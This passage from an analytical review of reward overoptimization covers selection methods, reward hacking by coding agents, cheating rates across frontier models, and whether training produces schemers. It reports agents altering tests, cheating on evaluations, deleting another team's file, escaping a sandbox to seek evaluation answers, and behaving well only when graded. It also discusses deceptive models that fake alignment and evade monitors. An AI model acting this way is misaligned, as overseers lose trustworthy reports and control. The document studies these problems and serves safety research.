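Even when V is bounded, its average can have more than one turning point as n grows, contrary to a theorem that HedgeTune relies on. For example, suppose V is 1 for answers between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the proxy score and for the top 1 in 10,000, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n, the average V is 0.71 at 25 draws, about 0.05 at 450, and nearly 1 at 100,000. The theorem's claim does hold for best-of-n if V rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases, which may be a reasonable assumption after averaging over many prompts. Without that assumption, HedgeTune could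 settle on the wrong turning point.

The researchers tested the method on small proxies with 44 million parameters, using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and an established reward model as V. When V rose and then fell as n increased, tuning n found the peak. The best choice was no selection when the proxy was always at odds with V. They also tuned soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and favors high scores without always picking the highest. In an artificial test where the proxy was misleading for its top 5 percent of answers, soft best-of-n improved V by about 10 percent over ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onward.

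HedgeTune assumes that future answers come from the same base distribution as the calibration set. If a developer tunes one n for all prompts, some prompts will get too much selection and others too little.

### Adjusting the caution for each prompt

Best-of-Tails, introduced by Hsu and colleagues in March 2026, adjusts how cautiously it optimizes for each prompt based on the shape of the upper tail of the proxy scores. Its weights range from the exponential weights of a KL penalty to the milder linear weights of a chi-squared penalty, and they are closer to linear when the tail is heavy.

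A "heavy" tail here means that many answers score near the maximum of 1, which is unrelated to heavy-tailed error. The researchers model the chance that a score is within g of the maximum as g^(1/κ), so a larger κ means a heavier tail. About one answer in 10 billion scores above 0.9 when κ = 0.1, compared with about 79 percent of answers when κ = 10.

Hsu and colleagues argue that when high scores are rare, aggressive selection is needed to find them and changes the distribution little on average. When many answers score near the top, they expect aggressive selection to carry more risk and bring less gain. They tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, using models with up to 7 billion parameters and up to 1,024 draws. V eventually fell under best-of-n and levelled off early under the chi-squared method. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than the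 chi-squared method and avoided the decline seen under best-of-n.

The results are encouraging, but the method uses only proxy scores, so it can't check whether the top answers are good. With 1,024 draws, it estimates κ from the 32 highest scores. If the cutoff is 0.7, an exploit that scores 0.9 adds only about 0.03 to the estimate. The method could then treat high scores as rare for that prompt and select aggressively, which would favor the exploit. It therefore assumes that the base distribution rarely produces an isolated, badly overrated answer. On prompts with many high scores, it also loses some of the gain that a reliable proxy would allow.

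### Improving the proxy instead

Developers can also try to reduce the errors with an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest. This works best when the models make different mistakes, because an answer that every model overrates will still score too high. If the errors of four models have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error by 21 percent, and adding more models cannot bring the total reduction above 29 percent.

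Aouad and colleagues cite studies on ensembles, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title summarizes the finding as "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". In 2026, Hsu and colleagues still listed ensembles as a future improvement to their own method. An ensemble depends on its members disagreeing about the base model's rare, overrated answers. Taking the ensemble's lowest score also gives up some excellent answers, because a single model that underrates an unusual answer is enough to reject it.

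Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons is another option, which Gao and colleagues predicted would delay the downturn. Aouad and colleagues leave the choice of new comparisons to future work, but in their model, choosing comparisons well seems to have limited benefits. With error-free labels, a knockout tournament finds the best of M + 1 responses in M comparisons, while comparing every pair covers only about √(2M) responses with the same number of comparisons. The tournament roughly doubles the useful budget in nats, but the gain grows only with the square root of log M.

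The main benefit of fresh data probably lies outside that model, because new comparisons can cover answers the original model almost never wrote. But refreshing the data also changes the base distribution for the next round. If each of three rounds can make an answer up to 100 times as likely, together they can make it up to a million times as likely as it was at the start. A check of the original model's answers would then be weak evidence about the final model, so developers need to test the proxy again in each round.

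## Do AI agents exploit their rewards more as training and capability grow?

A coding agent asked to fix a program can earn its reward by repairing the program or by altering the test that checks it. Altering the test is reward hacking, which *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines as behavior that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way. The proxy here is usually a program that checks the result. Such a program is harder to fool than a reward model, but an agent with access to the right files can change the check itself.

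In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) put this kind of tampering at the top of a hierarchy of exploits, above padding answers, faking the reasoning behind them and manipulating a judge. They expect models to move up the hierarchy as optimization intensifies. It is hard to tell whether models do, because some studies vary how long developers train one model, others how capable the model is, and others how many attempts it gets at each task.

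### Training, skill and retries have different effects

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. It solves a task properly in 20 percent of attempts, passes by altering the tests in 1 percent and fails in the rest. If it retries until the tests pass, 1 in 21 accepted results is a cheat. Allowing more retries can't raise that share, because a cheat scores no higher than a proper solution.

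| Case | Proper solution | Altered test | Cheats among passing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Better programmer | 60% | 1% | 2% |
| Better at programming and at cheating | 60% | 10% | 14% |
| Original agent, impossible task | 0% | 1% | 100% |

So a more capable model may cheat more or less, depending on which of its abilities improved and how hard the tasks are.

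Training changes how often an agent produces each behavior. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. The logarithm of a behavior's weight grows in proportion to the behavior's frequency times its average advantage over the group. For the original agent, proper solutions and altered tests have the same advantage, but proper solutions are 20 times as common, so they gain weight 20 times as fast on this scale. On the impossible task, training reinforces only altering the test.

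A related formula for the reward itself, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains across 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79. The developers used such predictions to suppress habits like unnecessary formatting, so the result supports the general approach but does not test it on cheating.

### One model at different stages of training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares checkpoints (saved copies) from different points in one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. It measures reward-seeking, which it defines as how much a checkpoint's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

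Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could hard-code the answers to some tests but refrains because it expects a grader to notice. This model seeks reward but behaves as intended. The boat in a well-known racing-game experiment, which spun in circles to collect reward, hacked its reward without any concept of a grader.

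When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers kept these claims out of the prompt because a capable model might recognize them as a test. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty.

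| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap is more informative than the individual rates. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level on the early checkpoint, probably because all the documents made honesty more prominent.

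The team also tested the model on choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Its choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

This is the most direct evidence that more training can make a model give more weight to its grader. But the model also became more capable during the run, so the evidence doesn't separate the effect of training from that of capability, nor does it show that exploits became more frequent. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and acted to please them in 39 to 42 percent, so these more visible signs barely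 differed.

The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. One replication on a different model can't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every such training run produces reward-seekers.

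### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Training can spread a trait that nobody rewards directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The idea is easiest to see for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each attempt's probability by exp(λU), where λ is 1/β. Differentiating the average of any trait T with respect to λ gives

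$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[T]}{d\lambda} = \mathrm{Cov}(T, U).$$

Suppose 10 percent of attempts cheat. If cheating attempts pass 90 percent of the time and honest ones 40 percent, the covariance between cheating and passing is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045, and training makes cheating more common. If better tests cut the pass rate of cheating attempts to 10 percent, the covariance is −0.027, and the same training makes cheating rarer. The hitchhiking paper reports a simulation that kept the reward function fixed and varied only how common an unrewarded trait was and how it correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

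*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a framework of this kind, Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

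A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment appears in one in 100 attempts there, while the habit of working out what the grader checks appears in one in a million. The trick is then 10,000 times as common, which puts it 9.2 ahead on a natural-log scale. Suppose also that the full training run adds 20 to the log-weight of any behavior that is rewarded throughout.

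| Equally frequent environments | Gain for the trick | Gain for the habit | More common afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | Trick, by 10,000 times |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | Habit, by 2 times |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | Habit, by 6,600 times |

*Physics of RL*, a separate toy model, has a similar trade-off. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at first. But both calculations could overstate how easily this happens. Under the Beam rule, a behavior that appears once in a million attempts gains weight extremely slowly, so a real training run might end before it spreads.

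Variety alone doesn't favor reward-seeking over doing what the developers intended, because both are general strategies and gain from variety equally. Reward-seeking does better only where the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend. Suppose reward-seeking always earns a reward of 1, and honest work does too, except in the 5 percent of environments with broken graders, where it earns 0. The average difference is 0.05, which multiplies the odds in favor of reward-seeking by exp(0.05λ). That factor is 2.7 at λ = 20 but about 22,000 at λ = 200. Under these assumptions, a small share of environments with broken graders matters much more as optimization gets stronger.

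### Changing weights, selecting outputs or rewriting prompts

Developers can also optimize an agent without training it, by selecting among its attempts or rewriting its instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares these methods in an exact calculation with five possible outputs and no language model.

| Output | Base probability | V | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
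| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and Proxy B overrates the most common one. The calculation models training as the ideal KL-penalized policy with λ up to 20, selection as best-of-n with up to 4,096 draws, and prompting as a family of distributions that can shift probability in only one direction, up to a fixed limit.

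Average V starts at 0.31. Under Proxy A, training raises it to 0.67 before it falls to 0.40. Selection raises it to 0.68 at eight draws, but it drops below 0.31 by 100 draws and ends near 0.10. With prompting, average V ends at 0.60 because prompting's limits prevent it from concentrating on output e.

Prompting is no longer safe under Proxy B, because its limits helped only when the exploit was rare. It ends with an average V of 0.04 and a proxy score of 0.87. Selection needs only four draws to bring V down to 0.05, since half of all outputs are already the overrated one.

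We can't rank the methods by their endpoints, because we have no basis for treating λ = 20 as equivalent to 4,096 draws. The calculation varies optimization pressure within each method and keeps the model's capability fixed. It shows that the location of the flaw can matter more than the method, but it provides no evidence about how often real agents cheat.

The paper mentions a case from production in which an automatic revision to a prompt raised a judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at finding defects did not change. This result is milder than the collapse in the five-output example.

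### Do more capable models cheat more?

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reported that more capable agents often got higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the goal was short journeys. Smaller networks let a car merge onto a highway, but larger ones kept it stopped on the ramp, which kept the other cars moving fast. The change was sudden, and the researchers called such changes phase transitions. They counted both network size and training time as forms of capability, so their general conclusion does not separate the effects of the two.

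Later work does not support a simple rule that more capable models exploit their rewards more. In the reward-model experiments of 2022, a larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. The evidence on agents is mixed. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a Palisade Research test in which models had to beat the chess engine Stockfish. OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88 percent of its runs, while the earlier o1-preview attempted to in 36 percent. The newer model cheated more, but honest play had practically no chance of winning.

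The UK's AI Security Institute found no rise in cheating among newer models. It tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all of them broke the rules at least sometimes. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent. The differences between these three could be due to chance. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8 percent.

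The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, found a far wider spread. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Some of the figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

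| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models and cheats least, so high capability doesn't have to bring a high rate of cheating. Greater capability might even reduce cheating, since an agent that can do the work properly has less need of a shortcut. But capability is unlikely to explain all the differences between models. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while some closed models from other leading companies cheated more than any open-weight model in the test. This suggests that how developers train their models matters a lot.

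The spread doesn't measure the effect of optimization pressure, because the models also differ in size, data, amount of reinforcement learning and safety training, and the tracker has only one rate for each finished model. Measuring that effect would require following one model through training, as Højmark and colleagues did, or giving it more attempts at the same tasks. Even a rate of 0.8 percent per run means a 55 percent chance of at least one cheat in 100 independent runs.

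A low rate of reward hacking also doesn't limit how serious each case is. Hu and colleagues write that reward hacks have become more sophisticated and varied as models have become more capable. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Weaker agents attempting the same thing would probably have failed.

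### Flawed tests, bad incentives and safety training

Flawed tests cause some of the cheating. In one of the UK institute's tasks, a configuration error made an honest solution impossible, and the model kept trying until it ran code that reached internet services outside the institute's systems. This is the impossible task from the first table, where any success has to be a cheat. Counts of cheating can also be wrong, because human reviewers and AI judges can both misclassify what an agent did. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by building known exploits into coding tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one.

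An agent's situation can also change how often it cheats, without any change to the model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. These agents had received no further training, so a large difference in cheating rates does not necessarily mean that developers optimized one model harder than another.

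Flawed tests matter even more during training, where they can teach a model to cheat habitually. Højmark and colleagues also measured versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Under this explanation, more optimization leads to more exploitation because the training environments reward exploitation, and repairing them could reverse the trend. This also seems to be the best reading of the covariance argument. But the repairs are difficult because developers have to find the exploits before their models do.

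Safety training probably explains much of the difference between finished models. The UK institute attributes cheating largely to training methods, including alignment training, and not to capability alone. OpenAI reports that adding a small share of examples of beneficial traits to an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture improved alignment more broadly. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, whereas OpenAI's current models have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test. This fits the explanation, but the models are several generations apart and were tested differently, so the comparison can't show how much safety training contributed.

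Training against cheating can also hide it. Hu and colleagues warn that if developers penalize only the hacks a monitor detects, the model may learn hacks that the monitor misses. They propose keeping what the model learns from detected hacks in a separate set of parameters and deleting those parameters after training. In small models, this also prevented hacks that the monitor couldn't detect.

A reward-seeking model may behave well in an evaluation only because it expects someone to grade it. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between a grader and a user as a test, and siding with the user. Low cheating rates are therefore better evidence of how a model behaves when it expects someone to check its work than when it doesn't.

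## Can a trained model be treated as if an adversary had chosen it?

Two models can give the same answers throughout training and still behave very differently in use. Training is a form of selection in which the candidates are whole models. The proxy U is how well a model fits the training data, which developers measure with the loss, a number that falls as the fit improves. The true goal V is how well the model behaves once people use it.

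Many models usually fit the data, and nobody knows in advance which one training will find. Some researchers therefore assume the worst case. They hold that an argument for a training method's safety should work for any of these models, as if an adversary had chosen which one training finds.

### A standard for judging methods

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, gives reasons for working this way in *My research methodology*. Christiano wants to prevent models that strategically deceive people and resist correction. Whether most proposals would work depends on what neural networks learn and how this changes as they grow, which is hard to know in advance. Christiano instead looks for methods for which there is no plausible story of how they could produce such a model.

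In one of these stories, an AI predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan and picks the plan whose predicted video people rate highest. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it may pick a plan that tampers with the cameras so that they show a convincing fiction. Christiano thought this was likely to happen eventually but far from certain, and the story's plausibility was enough for him to reject the method.

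This approach can be fast, because it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to predict how it will behave in practice. A method that passes also has a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can describe yet. Christiano put the chance of finding such a method at 25 to 50 percent, and expected it to need much experimental work afterwards.

Some of the stories involve models that real networks would probably never become, such as one that predicts events by simulating atoms. Christiano answers that capable networks will probably reason in ways that include simple steps of this kind, so a method that fails on simple models is unlikely to work on complicated ones. He does discard stories that turn out to be impossible. For example, a detailed simulation of atoms can't include the computer that runs it, so that story had to change.

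Unless we limit which models count as plausible, no training method could pass a worst-case test. A model that gets every training example right could do anything on the next input, so no amount of data would rule out disaster.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, compares this kind of worst-case thinking to cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening, because a method that works under this assumption also works in easier conditions. Shlegeris warns against confusing this assumption with a belief that something is really choosing the worst option, a mistake he admits to having made. Gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to lower the loss, has no intent to cause harm. If a few dangerous models could get through training, the risk depends on how often training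 produces them.

### What would training actually pick?

Predicting which model comes out requires some account of how training chooses. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe an idealized version in which the chance of ending up with particular parameters θ is proportional to

$$\rho(\theta) \, e^{-L(\theta)},$$

where ρ is their probability before training and L is the total loss over the training data. This has the same form as the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Scherlis and Belrose doubt that real training follows the formula exactly, but it is a useful starting point.

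Suppose that one good model takes up a thousandth of the parameter space, because many settings of the parameters produce the same behavior, and that a million harmful models take up one ten-billionth each, or a ten-thousandth together. The table shows the chance that training produces a harmful model rather than the good one. Where the good and harmful models don't fit the training data equally well, their losses differ by 0.01 per example.

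| Training examples | Harmful models fit better | All fit equally well | Good model fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 9% | 3.5% |
| 500 | 94% | 9% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 9% | 0.0005% |

Harmful models could fit the training data better than harmless ones if the people who label it keep making the same mistake, such as preferring confident advice about burns to correct advice. More examples from the same people then make a harmful model almost certain. Training selects a harmful model, as an adversary would, because the proxy ranks harmful models first.

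When the models tie on loss, the chance that training picks a harmful one stays at 1 in 11 however much data there is. An adversary would pick a harmful model every time, and a random draw from a list of the models would do so 99.9999 percent of the time. Training does so far less often in this example because the good model takes up ten times as much space as all the harmful ones together. If the shares were reversed, training would usually pick a harmful model, even though it doesn't select for harm.

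Real training also has to choose between behaviors that earn the same reward. A comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, describes a video game experiment by Langosco and colleagues. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, so going right earned the same reward as going to the coin, and the agent learned to go right. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, but the developers had to know which difference to test.

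### Overfitting, and why large networks often avoid it

A model overfits when it matches its training data in ways that don't carry over to new data, for example by memorizing the answers. Overfitting is often an extremal effect. Among ordinary models, a better fit to the training data usually means better performance on new data, but this relation can fail to hold among models that fit the training data perfectly.

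In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network and a linear model to classify 50,000 small photographs. Both models had more than five parameters per photograph, and both learned to classify every photograph correctly. On new photographs, the linear model was right 49 percent of the time and the network 92 percent.

Networks can overfit just as badly. The same researchers trained a network on photographs of house numbers, adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. It had 28.2 percent accuracy on new images, compared with 97.1 percent for a network trained with the ordinary loss, although both had perfect accuracy on the original training data. An adversary choosing among networks that fit the data would want one like the network trained with the altered loss, but ordinary training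 avoids such networks. In a simpler task, the researchers found bad networks close to every point they checked along the path that training took.

Their explanation is that good networks take up much more of the parameter space. The region of low loss around the good house-number network was at least 10^10,000 times as large as the region around the bad one. In a network with 270,000 parameters, a region only 9 percent wider in every direction has about 10^10,000 times the volume.

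Scherlis and Belrose use the name "volume hypothesis" for the idea that a network's architecture gives simple functions more of parameter space, and that training picks from the low-loss region roughly in proportion to volume. They also found that networks that generalize badly take up less of that space. Earlier work by Chiang and colleagues, which they cite, tested the idea more directly by applying threshold selection to whole networks, guessing parameters at random until the loss fell below a cutoff. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones.

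#### The largest region is not always the best

A preference for large regions can also favor a worse model. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) compares networks trained on 600, 6,000 and 60,000 handwritten digits. All three networks fit the 600 digits in the smallest set, but the two trained on more data were much more accurate on new digits. Those two also took up much smaller regions, which is why training on the 600 digits alone never produced networks like them.

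Training still doesn't select networks the way an adversary would. Fan and colleagues also trained networks on extra digits with deliberately wrong labels, and these networks generally took up smaller regions than those from ordinary training. Training therefore tends to miss both unusually good and unusually bad solutions. Adding correct data helps because it shrinks the regions of poorer solutions faster than those of better ones.

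The result of training also depends on the starting point. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) showed that ordinary gradient descent, when started from a deliberately bad point, can reach a network that fits the training data perfectly but generalizes badly. Standard techniques such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, removed the effect.

Once the loss reaches its minimum, further ordinary training doesn't change the network, even if it performs poorly on new data. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) started from a network with perfect training accuracy but only 48 percent accuracy on new data. Adding random noise to the labels moved the network to a flatter region of the loss and brought its accuracy on new data within 1 percent of what ordinary training achieves from a random start. When several networks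 have the same minimum loss, developers can therefore change which one training produces, as well as add data that gives them different losses.

These experiments measured accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data. A model that causes harm only in unusual situations could pass the same tests. Good generalization is therefore weaker evidence about V than about ordinary accuracy.

### Does it matter how many bad models there are?

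One argument for expecting harmful models is that many different goals could lead a capable AI to scheme, meaning to behave well in training while secretly planning to pursue something else. Only a few goals would make it behave well for the right reasons, so on this argument we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope respond that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function drawn at random from all those that fit the training problems would get only about 1 in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. But trained networks do learn to add, so we can infer very little from the number of bad functions about which function training will find.

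They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability if we have no reason to favor any of them. Under this rule, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then a random line across the circle, the chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we pick the line. The chance is 1/3 if we pick its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint along a given radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint anywhere in the circle.

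The post recommends studying how training selects models instead of arguing about how many there are. One commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any sensible way of dividing up the possibilities. The author answered that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution still made legs common. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence.

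The addition example refutes counts that give every function equal weight, but not counts that weight functions as the training process does. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one defender of counting argues that it amounts to favoring simplicity, because a simple model leaves more of its specification free to vary. Weighted this way, the argument correctly predicts that networks generalize, but most of the weight could still fall on models with bad goals. Another commenter asked what counting adds once we have the weights. That seems to be the right question, because one good model outweighed a million harmful ones in the earlier table, and different weights would have reversed the result.

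Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting an argument for a high probability isn't enough to justify such a low one. They do give some direct reasons to think scheming is unlikely. One is that networks favor functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it can get away with something. This is the right kind of evidence, but they cover it only briefly and don't measure how strongly it counts against scheming.

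### Does a trained agent look for flaws in its grader?

Even if a grader has exploitable flaws, the agent it trains won't necessarily look for them. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, makes this point with a story about a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy wants to do whatever his mother would *judge* to be hard work. As he gets cleverer, he searches for plans that exploit her judgement. If she has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly favours plans that involve that teacher, the boy spends more time near him. In the other version, the boy cares about hard work itself. He has no reason to look for plans that fool his mother, because fooling her wouldn't mean he was working hard.

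Turner considers it hopeless to build agents like the first boy, because a strong enough search will find flaws in any realistic grader. But his criticism applies to agents that aim for high grades, and developers can use a grader in training without producing such an agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the grader also scores only what the agent actually does, so the reward for an exploit can't reinforce it if the agent never tries it.

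This is a good reason not to assume that a trained agent will use every exploit in its reward. But it doesn't show that training produces agents like the second boy. The o3 checkpoints that came to depend more on what they believed their grader rewarded seem to have become more like the first. Training can also reinforce an exploit that an agent stumbles on often enough, whatever the agent originally cared about.

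In the comments on Thomas and Kwa's 2023 post, a reader objected to treating training like selection by score, because gradient descent has so many built-in biases. Kwa replied that someone would have to engineer those biases to favor V over error, since training optimizes only the proxy. Because reinforcement learning and best-of-n had shown improvement and overoptimization at the same relative rate in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, Kwa assumed by default that training does about as well as simple selection.

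That is a reasonable default for training against a reward model. But proxy scores kept rising in those experiments, so they provide little evidence about how training chooses between models with equal scores. Simple selection also didn't behave like an adversary in them, so if training resembles best-of-n, the resemblance is a reason to worry about overoptimization, but not to expect the worst model that fits the data.

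### Training can miss even its stated objective

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that training succeeds in optimizing the proxy. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call the belief that a trained model satisfies its stated objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and argue that it practically never holds. They divide the shortfall into approximation error (the network can't represent the ideal function exactly), estimation error (the training data is only a sample of what the model will meet in use), and optimization error (training stops before it finds the best possible fit).

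| Model | Loss in use |
|---|---|
| Ideal function | 0.10 |
| Best the network can represent | 0.12 |
| Best fit to the training data | 0.20 |
| What training returns | 0.15 |

In this invented example, the approximation error is 0.02, the estimation error is 0.08 and the optimization error is −0.05, for a total shortfall of 0.05. The optimization error can be negative because a model that stops short of the best fit to its training data can do better in use, which is why developers often stop training early to avoid overfitting. Maier and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that none of the three errors can be negative.

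They add that the stated objective is only a proxy for what the developers want. Since nobody can write V down exactly, nobody can know how the error is distributed or predict the point where more optimization starts to do harm. They think it plausible that, by default, optimizing general-purpose AI further will eventually lower V, and they also expect capable agents to resist correction. They therefore call for limiting optimization, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent.

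The shortfall is real, but that doesn't show that it is large or that it grows into a disaster. Part of their case is that far more functions fit the training data than are optimal, and the addition example undermines that kind of counting argument. Restricting the model's capacity could also backfire. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones. The argument for a safety margin is more convincing where nobody can measure V, and it doesn't depend on training being adversarial.

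### When the model itself is the adversary

A trained model that pursues its own goal is a separate problem because it can choose its actions with its overseers in mind. Shlegeris thinks worst-case reasoning is basically right here. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposals for hidden dangers, a sufficiently capable AI will probably find a danger they miss, so it doesn't help that only a small share of its possible actions would be devastating. This is adversarial Goodhart, with the model manipulating the proxy.

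Suppose training has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing such a model, and the model would have 100 ways to do serious damage, and its overseers block 99 of them. If it picked one at random, the overall chance of damage would be 1 in 100,000. If it can find the one they missed, the chance is 1 in 1,000, the same as if they had blocked none. Making training ten times less likely to produce such a model would still cut the risk tenfold.

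Such a model could also tie with a well-behaved model on purpose. If it understands that it is in training, it may give the right answers because this helps it pursue its own goal later. The two models then have the same loss, and more data of the same kind can't separate them. Which one training produces then depends on the built-in biases of the training process. One comment on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that deception takes extra computation, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. This could make training less likely to produce deceptive models, though the commenter thought the effect might be tiny.

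A model that searches for high-scoring plans isn't necessarily an adversary. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Given enough plans, they expect the system to pick something like endlessly cleaning the operating room without ever operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because the classifier was trained on past medical plans and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score. The chosen plan would be useless to the patient, but the system wouldn't be trying to outwit the hospital. A model with goals about the wider world and a good understanding of its overseers would be less limited in the plans it might choose.
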